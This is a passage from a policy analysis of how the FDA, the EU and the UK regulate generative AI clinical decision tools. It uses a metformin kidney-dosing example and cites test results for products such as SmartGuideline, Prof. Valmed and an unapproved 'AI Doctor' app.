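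The provider groups that asked FDA in October 2026 to hold developers accountable gave a similar reason. According to Vaidya, they argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals and medical groups had told FDA in an earlier consultation that AI devices needed monitoring after sale, but that this was the manufacturer's job. These groups have an interest in the outcome, since their members may have to check whatever developers don't. Their argument may still be right, but their interest is a reason to ask how much developers can see.

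Developers see less than the argument suggests, because their records contain questions and answers but usually not what happened to the patient. If the man in the example developed lactic acidosis, the developer would learn of it only if someone connected the illness to the answer and reported it. The case for requiring developers to prove safety is therefore strongest for errors in the corpus, the search and the model, and weaker for errors that depend on local facts, such as a change in the equation a laboratory uses.

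Hospitals' own position on stricter review is also mixed, since the American Hospital Association wants developers to do more, but not necessarily before hospitals can buy the product. The association sent the FDA recommendations on October 19, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). In earlier comments, which 24x7 reported, it complained that the 510(k) process limits how many uses a developer can apply for at once. In that process, a developer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and more than 96% of AI devices reach the market this way. The association suggested that detailed plans for monitoring devices after sale could make clearance faster.

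### What FDA put up for discussion

FDA's device center, the Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), released the paper on August 18, 2026. The 30-page paper includes 26 questions and grew out of a November 2024 public meeting of FDA's digital health advisers. According to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's page on the paper, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

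Many in the industry had expected draft guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy may be months or years away. It cites FDA's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

The paper starts by grading risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information without directing anyone, to directing an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting on its own. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. FDA might expect more evidence for software that acts more independently or could cause worse harm.

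Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the fullest account of FDA's examples. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers through FDA review, has a commercial interest in the subject. In these examples, software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while software that advises a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin carries a lot, even though it only supplies information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection without a clinician is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one.

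These examples suggest the following positions for three things that a retrieval-based tool could do:

| Function | What the software does | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quote a guideline or drug label | Gives information without directing action, as long as it adds no advice | Varies with the subject. A misquoted kidney limit for metformin could keep a patient on a drug that he should stop |
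| Recommend a dose | Gives information that directs action | Moderate for many drugs, severe for insulin |
| Place an order | Acts under supervision if a clinician must approve the order; otherwise acts on its own | Limited for a cystatin C test, severe for some drugs |

Tools can rank differently on the two axes. A tool that ordered a cystatin C test on its own would be more independent than one that recommended an insulin dose, but a wrong blood test would normally do far less harm than a wrong dose. Quoting a label can also effectively be an instruction, as when a tool calculates an eGFR of 28.7 and then quotes the cut-off of 30 for stopping the drug.

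FDA recognizes this problem. It treats directiveness as a matter of degree and judges it by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency is also considering how to assess conversations that begin with information and move toward directing care. A clinician might first ask for the metformin label's limits, then give the man's creatinine, and finally ask whether to stop the drug. A test that covered only the first question would miss the risky part of the conversation.

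FDA also suggests that the risk may be higher when patients use a tool, because they are less able to check the answer. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA raises the same question about generalists who use a tool in place of specialists. The concern also applies to specialists who use OpenEvidence outside their own field.

### Benchmarks first, then clinical confirmation

FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to review before sale, based loosely on how physicians train and qualify. MedTech Dive explains that a tool that accepts any question has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. Examiners can't test a physician on every possible case either, so they sample a range of skills, and supervisors then watch the physician work.

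The software equivalent of the exam is benchmarking, which means running the product on large sets of test questions away from patients. FDA lists ten elements that a benchmark could cover, and the developer would use those that suit the product:

- **Safety:** recognizing emergencies, staying within the product's scope, and being honest about uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering and analyzing information, calculation, and communication.
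- **Generalizability:** giving consistent answers when the same question recurs in different forms, and performing equally well for different groups of patients.
- **Agentic competence:** planning and carrying out several steps safely, for products that act.

The metformin question would test at least five of these. The tool has to identify the contraindication, apply a dosing rule that depends on kidney function, and ask whether the man already takes the drug. Its answer should not change because the clinician leaves out his race, as it does when the tool uses the 2009 equation. The FDA also counts false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure, so a tool that gave 31.2 without mentioning the newer equation would fail even if it had copied the old formula correctly.

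None of the ten elements, as Innolitics lists them, specifically covers whether a tool's citations support its answers. A correct answer might get full marks on a benchmark of clinical knowledge even if its citation doesn't support it. This would be a serious omission for a retrieval-based tool, because the clinician is supposed to check the cited source.

The FDA would test the finished product as people will use it, not "the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model, often from another company, on which developers build their products. This approach suits retrieval-based tools because a test of the whole product would also catch failures in the search.

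The FDA would require whoever marks the answers, even a language model, to be independent of both the developer and the model supplier. It is also considering whether outside organizations could run parts of the assessment or maintain the test questions. Public question sets have known weaknesses. A model's training data may include the answers, the best models may all score near the top, and the questions may not resemble real practice.

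Clinical confirmation would follow benchmark testing, because a benchmark cannot show how people will use a product. The FDA describes five methods, from running the tool on past cases to a prospective study with patients, and does not think every product needs the most demanding one. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the tool with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice.

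### Updates and the model behind the product

Software can change much faster than a physician's knowledge does. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA lists models, prompts and retrieval strategies among the things that can change. A developer can alter the answers without changing the language model, by adding documents to the corpus or changing how the software ranks them.

FDA describes three ways to monitor a tool after release: repeating the original benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real answers, and watching for a decline in performance. For changes the developer can foresee, FDA suggests a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the developer will test them, and which FDA authorizes in advance. A plan for the metformin tool could let the developer replace a superseded guideline within days, provided the new version passed a fixed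 set of kidney questions. This would address much of the complaint about delay.

Developers have a harder time planning for changes that someone else makes. If a supplier updates the model beneath a product, the new version might start calculating eGFR from memory instead of using the retrieved passage. FDA asks how developers should detect such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics advises developers to negotiate notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version of the model.

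The FDA also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model supplier would send the FDA confidential information about its model, and developers could, with the supplier's permission, refer to the file in their applications. The file might cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to announce updates. It would not authorize the model for any medical use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that each developer would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective.

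Master files could save effort where many products use the same model, but suppliers don't have to file anything, and FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". Confidentiality makes filing more attractive to suppliers, but it would also keep the information from hospitals and clinicians. A developer who could choose between suppliers might try to make a file a condition of buying, though a small developer would have little power to do so.

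### Objections from industry and from regulatory specialists

FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, supports the two axes in principle but objects to several ways FDA might use them.

The Chamber's first concern is that FDA has not given clear criteria for placing a product on the grid, so developers might describe similar tools differently and reviewers might disagree about where they belong. It wants worked examples from several areas of medicine. It also wants the grid to inform how much evidence a developer needs without becoming an unofficial replacement for the legal device classes, which run from Class I for low risk to Class III for high risk. Covington also finds it unclear how the grid relates to those classes. These criticisms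 are fair, and the metformin example supports them because the same sentence from a drug label can inform or direct depending on what comes before it.

The Chamber also rejects the idea that a tool is riskier simply because patients use it. It argues that risk depends on how the answer leads to action, so information that a patient brings to a later appointment is less risky than advice to change a dose immediately. This argument is consistent with the FDA's second axis, but it assumes that the patient waits for the appointment.

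The Chamber has a more basic objection to the competency approach. It argues that "competency" suggests a general, human-like ability, whereas FDA should ask how well a device does particular tasks for its intended use, where it fails and what precautions it needs. One practical reason for this caution is that exam results can reveal less about a language model than about a physician. People who can answer hard questions can usually manage easier ones, but language models often have less predictable gaps. A model might pass a specialist exam and still use an outdated kidney equation. FDA proposes adding clinical confirmation, and its ten elements already include specific tasks such as dosing. The two sides may therefore disagree more about what a good result allows a developer to claim than about the tests.

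Adrienne Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, doubts that the new vocabulary adds much. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), she writes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. In her view, the premarket ideas appear to fit existing procedures, while the ideas for control after sale may need new legal authority. She also notes that device makers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the product must do, but FDA does not discuss how to write one for a product whose outputs vary. She suggests that this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing.

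Other trade groups took similar positions before the paper came out. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, said new powers or rules were unnecessary until someone had identified gaps in the existing ones, RAPS reported. CTA, a technology trade association, wanted guidance specific to generative AI but no burdensome mandates. It admitted that few established protocols existed for who should monitor these tools or how. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale, according to MedTech Dive.

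The argument about locked models doesn't work for retrieval-based tools. A tool can have a locked model and a corpus that changes every week. It can even become wrong when nothing in it changes. On the day the kidney societies told laboratories to adopt the 2021 equation, every tool that relied on the 2009 one became outdated.

This example also supports the broader criticism that device regulation suits language models poorly, even when it covers a product's whole life. Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024) notes that FDA generally requires developers to prove safety and effectiveness for very specific clinical purposes, and argues that this won't work for generative AI. Lenz adds that current quality rules require new verification when a developer changes the design, but generative AI's performance can drift without any distinct change.

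One reply is to narrow the product. Innolitics describes a device from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines what the device does, under a clinician's supervision. A developer could similarly let a language model ask for the man's details and leave the eGFR calculation to ordinary software that uses a named equation. This makes testing much easier, but it gives up some of the freedom to ask almost anything, which clinicians value in a general tool.

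### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The other reply is to leave some of the proof until after release. The FDA says it is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if monitoring is stronger. Innolitics has campaigned for this since 2024 and considers it the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the product and its users change. It also argues that the cost of such a study can bankrupt a company before it earns anything.

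Statistics support part of this argument. If a developer tests 3,000 representative questions and finds no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that answers 30 million questions a month would give about 30,000 dangerous answers a month. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test questions without a dangerous error, assuming the test questions resemble the real ones.

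But monitoring has the same difficulty with rare errors. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 random answers a month, they would see an error that occurs in one of every 10,000 answers about once every ten months. Monitoring works better only if it is focused where errors are likely, for example by checking every answer about a drug whose guideline has just changed, or by asking the metformin question again after each update. Automated checks can cover far more answers than people can, and FDA asks whether software agents could do some of this monitoring.

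The trade also moves risk onto patients, because early use of a less tested product helps to reveal its faults. This may be acceptable for a tool that quotes guidelines, where a clinician can intervene and the developer can correct the corpus quickly. It is much harder to defend for a tool that places drug orders on its own, since the harm may occur before anyone reviews a sample. The trade also works only if somebody can act on bad results. FDA can refuse permission before a product is sold, but afterwards it has to find the problem and persuade or compel the developer to fix it, possibly under powers it does not yet have.

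The FDA has made a similar offer before. Lenz recalls guidance in which its device center said that data gathered after sale might allow it to authorize a device despite open questions about effectiveness. In her experience, the center has been reluctant to do this. It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. The FDA asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. In their comments, hospitals and device makers each want the other side to do more of it, or want less monitoring overall.

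### Tools that might never face the tests

These proposals apply only to medical devices. The FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now used in health care may fall outside its device oversight, and Covington notes that the agency doesn't say which. Arnold & Porter adds that the paper leaves the policy on decision-support software unchanged. A tool that meets the four exemption criteria would therefore not have to meet a benchmark, undergo clinical confirmation or be monitored.

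A tool that quotes a guideline to a clinician and shows its source is probably exempt. A tool that recommends a dose may be exempt, may benefit from FDA's enforcement discretion, or may be a device, depending on how it presents the advice and how urgent the decision is. A tool that places orders is probably a device, because it does more than support or advise a professional. The tests would then apply mainly to the more independent functions. Software that mostly finds and summarizes evidence, the function that made retrieval-based tools popular, could avoid them.

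Quoting a source to a professional is often the least risky of the three, so defenders of the boundary can say that this is the right result. But the exemption depends largely on whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice, while FDA's grid is based on how directive the function is and how much harm an error could do. A tool that misquotes the maximum dose of a chemotherapy drug may be exempt and non-directive, and its error could still kill someone.

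The Chamber warns that if small differences on the grid lead to very different burdens, manufacturers will design around the categories rather than the actual risk. That incentive is even stronger at the line between a device and an exempt tool, where the burden drops to nothing. Some of the design changes would be good, such as offering alternatives and showing sources, but others might only change the wording. The Chamber still wants FDA to settle whether each function is a device before applying the grid, and says that the use of generative AI should not decide this by itself.

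A more radical answer is to license AI the way states license clinicians. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) reports on a JAMA Internal Medicine viewpoint that recommends this. It concludes that general-purpose language models already in clinical use probably meet the definition of a device, yet remain largely unregulated. A license could cover a broad range of abilities without separate approval for each use. However, it would cover exempt tools only if lawmakers wrote it to apply to them.

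A more modest option would need no new law. If independent organizations maintained shared benchmarks, developers of exempt tools could test their products on the same benchmarks as device makers, and a hospital could ask to see the scores before connecting a product to its records. This would extend the provider groups' demand that developers answer for safety to products that FDA does not regulate as devices. Developers with good results would have a reason to publish them, but those with poor results could decline to take part, and clinicians could keep using their products for free.

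## How Europe and the United Kingdom regulate these tools as medical devices

In the European Union (EU), a tool that helps a professional treat an individual patient is normally a medical device, so its developer must prove it is safe even if a clinician can check its answers. EU law has no counterpart to the US exemption for software that lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations. The United Kingdom's rules are based on older EU directives, and its regulator is testing how well they suit AI. Both jurisdictions provide some evidence of what happens when the law requires developers to prove safety.

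### When a search tool becomes a medical device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers any product, including software, that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Advertising can be evidence of that intention, as can the label and instructions. A developer that sells a tool to hospitals as a treatment adviser has therefore probably declared a medical purpose, even if its terms of use call the tool a literature search.

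MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) explains how to apply this definition. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. It issued a revision on June 17, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). Leaving aside software that controls or accompanies other devices, a late working copy of the revision asks roughly three questions:

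1. Does the software do more with data than store, archive, transmit, compress or simply search it?
2. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
3. Does its maker intend it for a medical purpose?

If the answer to all three is yes, the software is a medical device. The amount of harm it could do affects only its class.

"Simple search" means finding records by matching their metadata, or retrieving information as a library catalogue does. Software that interprets, calculates or creates medical information for a medical purpose can be a device. A catalogue returns a document somebody else wrote, and the reader has to work out what it means for the patient. It makes sense to treat software that does part of this work differently, because it produces a new statement, which can be wrong even when every document is right.

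MDCG also says that a search is not "simple" if it uses natural language processing and contributes to a medical purpose. Dense retrieval, which searches by meaning, is natural language processing. A developer therefore can't rely on the exception just because the product has a search box. Three versions of the metformin tool show where the line probably falls:

| Function | What the clinician gets | Likely status in the EU |
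|---|---|---|
| Document search | A list of drug labels and guidelines that mention metformin and the kidneys | Not a device |
| Cited summary | A paragraph on what those documents recommend for patients with poor kidney function | Depends on the declared purpose |
| Patient-specific recommendation | An eGFR of 28.7 calculated from the man's creatinine, with advice to stop the drug | A device |

The cited summary is hard to classify because a language model writes new text, which goes beyond retrieval, but the text may not concern any particular patient. The guidance places scientific literature and generic treatment pathways outside the MDR because they are not about individual patients. A summary of the metformin label could count as generic. But if the clinician types in the man's age and creatinine, the same product gives an answer about him. A developer who invites such questions will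 find it hard to argue that the tool only summarizes literature.

The recommendation is much more clearly a device function. MDCG's examples of devices include software connected to patient records that suggests dose adjustments or flags possible drug interactions for patients with kidney impairment. FDA lists fairly similar alerts among its examples of exempt software. The two systems treat nearly the same function in opposite ways because US regulators consider whether the professional can review the advice, while EU regulators consider whether the advice is for a patient.

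### How Rule 11 sets the class

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. For most medical software the class depends on Rule 11. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause:

- a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, which puts it in class IIb;
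- death or an irreversible deterioration, which puts it in class III.

Manufacturers can declare for themselves that most class I devices comply. For devices in class IIa or higher, they need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated to assess devices.

Lactic acidosis is sometimes fatal, so a literal reading of Rule 11 could put even the metformin tool in class III. The guidance sets a milder test, based on whether wrong information from the software is "reasonably likely" to lead to such harm. It also refers developers to an international table that combines the importance of the information with the seriousness of the patient's condition. A developer could argue that the tool belongs in class IIa or IIb because few patients with borderline kidney function develop lactic acidosis.

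This argument is harder to make for a tool that answers questions on all of medicine. When several parts of the rules apply to a device, the strictest one decides its class, and some of the thousands of possible questions will concern decisions that could lead to a patient's death. Developers therefore have a reason to narrow the declared purpose.

### What the AI Act will add, and when

A retrieval-based tool that is a medical device will usually also have to comply with the EU's AI Act, which covers AI in all industries. The Act applies to developers who sell in the EU even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" AI. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI can fall into this category if it is a product, or a safety component of a product,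 covered by certain EU laws, including the MDR. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product, so software in class IIa or above normally qualifies.

Four of the requirements matter most for retrieval-based tools:

- **Data governance (Article 10).** The developer must manage the quality of the data for training, validating and testing the system, and examine them for bias.
- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must automatically record events that help people to trace risks and monitor its operation.
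- **Transparency (Article 13).** Hospitals must get instructions that let them interpret the output and that describe the system's accuracy and limitations.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The design must let the people in charge understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output.

Logging could be especially useful. If the log includes the passages the model received, an investigator could see whether the 2009 kidney equation was in them or came from the model's training. The Act doesn't specifically require developers to log passages, so whether logs include them will depend largely on how developers and standards bodies interpret it.

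The AI Act's rules on data governance, in Article 10, fit these tools less well. The corpus a tool retrieves from is neither training data nor test data, so Article 10 arguably does not cover an outdated document in it. The developer would still have to deal with such documents under the Act's rules on risk management and accuracy, but those rules don't mention a corpus either.

None of these four requirements applies to medical devices yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. Developers of high-risk AI in medical devices now have until August 2, 2028, to comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026. A major reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards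 that developers would use to show compliance. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Some lighter rules already apply. For example, since December 2, 2026, certain developers of content-generating AI that was on the market before August have had to follow the Act's transparency rules for AI-generated content. These rules concern whether people can tell that AI produced something, so they don't help detect an outdated equation.

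### The dispute over medical devices' place in the Act

Annex I of the EU's AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Medical devices are in Section A, whose products must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the EU builds the high-risk requirements into each product's own law.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider reform of the MDR, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). On March 26, 2026, the European Parliament voted by a large majority for the move in its position on the separate law amending the AI Act, Medical Device Network reported. The member states' governments disagreed and prevailed in the final negotiations on May 7. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes how machinery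 moved to Section B, but medical devices did not.

To reduce duplication, the compromise adds Article 2(13), which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by August 2, 2027. All four requirements above fall within those articles, so it is still uncertain how many will apply in full to a clinical tool in 2028. Article 2(13) does not cover Article 26, which sets duties for organizations that use high-risk AI, such as hospitals.

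The dispute has now moved to the reform of the MDR. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the trade association of device makers, calls that reform "the critical vehicle" for getting a single set of rules. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against using the reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its statement *Medizinprodukte* says that the governments' position on the reform would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Both associations have money at stake, since some of the TÜV-Verband's members certify devices.

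The Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Parliament and the governments must then agree on a text, so medical devices remain in Section A as of early December 2026.

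### Prof. Valmed, a certified tool

Prof. Valmed, a German retrieval-based tool built on a language model, has passed the European process. VDE (2025) announced in April 2025 that a notified body had certified it in class IIb. VDE, a German technology association that worked with the developer, describes it as the first AI tool for clinical decision support to receive such a certificate. The tool is intended to help medical professionals by giving recommendations, including on diagnosis.

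The tool does more than summarize literature. The developer's chief executive, Vera Roedel, says in T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* that every analysis draws on the patient's history, records and clinical context, and that source references support all recommendations. T-Systems, a commercial partner, describes the product as covering all of clinical medicine. If so, the notified body accepted class IIb for a very broad tool, despite the literal wording of Rule 11 on decisions that could cause death. Either it judged that such harm was not reasonably likely, or the declared purpose contains limits that the marketing leaves out.

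It is harder to find out how well the tool works. The MDR requires manufacturers to support their claims with clinical evidence, which the notified body reviews, but it requires a public summary of that evidence only for implants and class III devices. A hospital considering a class IIb tool may have to ask the developer for the results.

A planned rheumatology trial should provide some independent evidence. Its registration, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, describes a comparison of physicians who have access to Prof. Valmed with physicians who use conventional decision support. The researchers will test which group is better at identifying rheumatic diseases and listing possible diagnoses. A second copy of the registration lists 82 planned participants and a period from October 2025 to February 2026, but both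 copies list the trial as not yet recruiting. The comparison is good because it measures what physicians do with the tool and not just what the tool writes. However, it covers only one specialty, and the product was already certified by the planned start date.

### SmartGuideline and the UK's test program

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has published far more detail about SmartGuideline, a product from AutoMedica. SmartGuideline took part in the AI Airlock, a program in which the regulator and developers test AI devices together to learn where the current rules work, but taking part does not amount to approval.

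SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from official British guidance, mainly guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and parts of the British National Formulary, a standard drug reference. MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* says the tool does not answer if it lacks enough information. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* says the trial was meant to test whether retrieval could address regulators' main worries about language models, especially hallucinations (plausible but false statements).

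AutoMedica ran the tests, mostly in February 2025. UK doctors received questions drawn from NICE guidance or the formulary and put them to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which they were using. People then checked every answer. The developer tested an early prototype first and an improved version afterwards:

| Version | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
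| Prototype | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Prototype | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Improved | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Improved | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

An omission was a failure to answer or an incorrect statement that the information was unavailable. The prototype's strict safety rules made it reject questions with slightly unfamiliar wording. The improved version still gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria" for venous leg ulcers, although it could list the signs that a patient with one needs referral.

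The developer also asked SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each. The wording of the answers varied, but their meaning was very similar, with scores of 94% and 97% on two automated measures. Nineteen trainee general practitioners then tried the tool. All thought its answers had moderate or strong support from scientific and clinical consensus, and 83% found them moderately or strongly explainable. But 28% saw potential for bias, mostly because they thought the underlying guidelines didn't always represent diverse populations.

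The MHRA report rates the clinical risk of SmartGuideline as low and that of ChatGPT-4o as high. It concludes that its methods could help regulators and developers evaluate such products, and that improving safety may make answers less complete. The report is useful evidence that a carefully built retrieval tool can stay close to its sources, but this evidence has several limits.

The developer chose the sample size to detect a difference from an expected 5% error rate, not to find rare errors. With no hallucinations in 436 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 145, at the 95% confidence level. The questions also came from the guidance that SmartGuideline searches, which favors it over a general model and leaves its handling of questions that its corpus can't answer largely untested. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may differ for current models.

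A test for hallucinations would not necessarily catch an outdated source, which is the most important limitation for the metformin case. A tool that faithfully copied the 2009 equation from its corpus would get a perfect score. Omissions can also carry clinical risk, because a clinician who gets no warning about a drug may prescribe it. The report is too generous in concluding that omissions carry no such risk because they give the clinician nothing to act on.

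Another product in the same program, OncoFlow, suggests that retrieval alone does not guarantee such results. It matches breast cancer patients with treatment guidelines, and its best version found the relevant European or NICE guidance 92% of the time. It still had a hallucination rate of 3.4% and tended to overgeneralize where the guidelines had gaps. The two products' hallucination percentages come from different tasks, so they don't show that SmartGuideline is the better tool.

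### Where UK reform is heading

UK law already requires a device's benefits to outweigh its foreseeable risks, and expects developers to reduce those risks mainly through design. The MHRA now doubts that the present rules are enough, and its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* says existing frameworks "were not built to answer" many of the questions that AI raises. The AI Airlock's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes (MHRA, *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026).

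That phase found that, without guardrails, devices based on generative AI began to do things beyond their intended purpose, a finding that applies directly to general question-answering tools. This is a problem for a regulator that classifies products by intended purpose, because the developer's declaration no longer describes what the product does. The phase 2 work also supports human oversight and plans that allow changes in advance, similar to those the FDA is considering, provided the plans' limits reflect what matters clinically.

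The Airlock also examined monitoring. A dashboard called FAMOS tracks changes in an AI product's input data and output, and how often staff agree with it. Very high agreement might mean the product is excellent or nobody is checking it. The MHRA report calls human review "an ineffective mitigation strategy" for declining performance, because of automation bias. It also says that nobody has a clear method for deciding how large a change should trigger action.

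According to MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), these findings inform the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the agency on a new framework. Regulation is moving toward more monitoring and closer control of a product's purpose, but test findings and advice do not themselves change developers' legal duties.

### An unapproved app with millions of downloads

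A duty to prove safety has little effect if a developer ignores it. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app from the Hong Kong company Z APPs, appeared in the Google Play store in June 2023. It recorded blood pressure and offered an "AI Doctor" that used GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, to discuss symptoms and suggest diagnoses and treatments. Users could choose among five cartoon specialists and paid for each message with credits. By June 2024 the app had an estimated five million downloads and an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. On several dates it was among the 50 most popular free health and fitness apps in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland.

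Researchers tested it with three invented patients, and two physicians assessed the answers. All three were inadequate:

- A user had chest pain that got worse on the stairs. The app mentioned a possible heart problem but recommended making an appointment, when the user needed immediate care.
- A user had chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight. The app suggested jet lag and recommended light exercise, without mentioning a blood clot in the lungs, which can be fatal.
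- A user with a hereditary cancer gene was in despair. The app recommended talking to a health professional about the gene but did not address the user's mental health.

When users first opened the app, it showed a disclaimer that it was no substitute for professional advice. The researchers still concluded that its claimed medical purpose made it a medical device. Neither the app nor any of the other 15 language-model health applications they listed in November 2024 had approval in the EU or the US, though some of the others may not have needed it.

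Three conversations are too few to establish how often the app was wrong, and the app was a chatbot for the public, not a retrieval-based tool for clinicians. The case is still strong evidence about enforcement, because an app that was easy to find stayed on sale in the EU's five largest countries while the MDR was in force. But it isn't evidence that the US approach is better, because the US exemption doesn't cover software for patients. Apart from claims under the EU's Product Liability Directive, both systems depend on authorities or app stores noticing an illegal product and removing it.

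### What Europe gains and what it pays

The main benefit of the European approach is that somebody outside the company examines a tool before clinicians use it for patients. In the metformin case, a notified body could ask how the developer finds superseded documents and what happens when two sources conflict. Nobody has to ask the developer of an exempt US tool these questions. Under the European approach, the manufacturer must also keep evaluating the tool's safety after it goes on sale.

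European and US specialists still disagree about which kidney equation is right, and certification would not settle that. A notified body can check that the developer has a sound method for choosing and updating sources, but it would be poorly suited to deciding between the equations.

The burden of regulation is real but poorly measured. The European Union acknowledges that delays in the standards and national procedures made the AI Act's "compliance burden" heavier than expected. MedTech Europe says that overlapping rules risk slowing patients' access to new technology, but gives no figures. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at a professional conference also called for a simpler framework. The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't yet apply to medical devices, so their enforcement can't have caused delays, but developers may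 already be spending money to prepare for them.

Some people argue that companies withhold tools from Europe altogether because of its regulations. OpenEvidence's free service is for verified US clinicians, which fits this claim but doesn't prove it. A company might also start with one country because of language, publishers' licenses or the value of the market. A study that compared the launch dates of similar tools in the US and Europe and recorded the reasons developers gave at the time would provide better evidence.

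If tools do arrive later, patients miss any benefit they would have brought in the meantime, and doctors without a certified tool can use a general chatbot instead. The chatbot's maker may declare no medical purpose and so need no certificate. Strict rules for specialized products could therefore increase the use of products that nobody has assessed for medicine.

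## The view that hospitals should share responsibility

A European notified body assesses a product once on behalf of every hospital that might buy it. It can't know which equation a particular hospital's laboratory uses to estimate kidney function, or when the laboratory switched to it. Because of gaps like this, people who want hospitals to share responsibility argue that somebody has to test the tool where clinicians will use it, and that the hospital is in the best position to do so. They don't usually want the hospital to replace the developer or the clinician.

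### What the hospital can see

A tool can be right about metformin in general and still give poor advice at a particular hospital. Clinicians at a hospital that treats many people with kidney disease will ask it far more questions about patients near the eGFR cut-off of 30 than clinicians at a maternity hospital will. Hospitals also differ in which drugs they stock and prefer (their formularies) and in which bacteria resist which antibiotics. Advice to order a cystatin C test is less useful on its own if the sample goes to an outside laboratory and the result takes a week, because the clinician also needs to know what to do about the metformin in the meantime.

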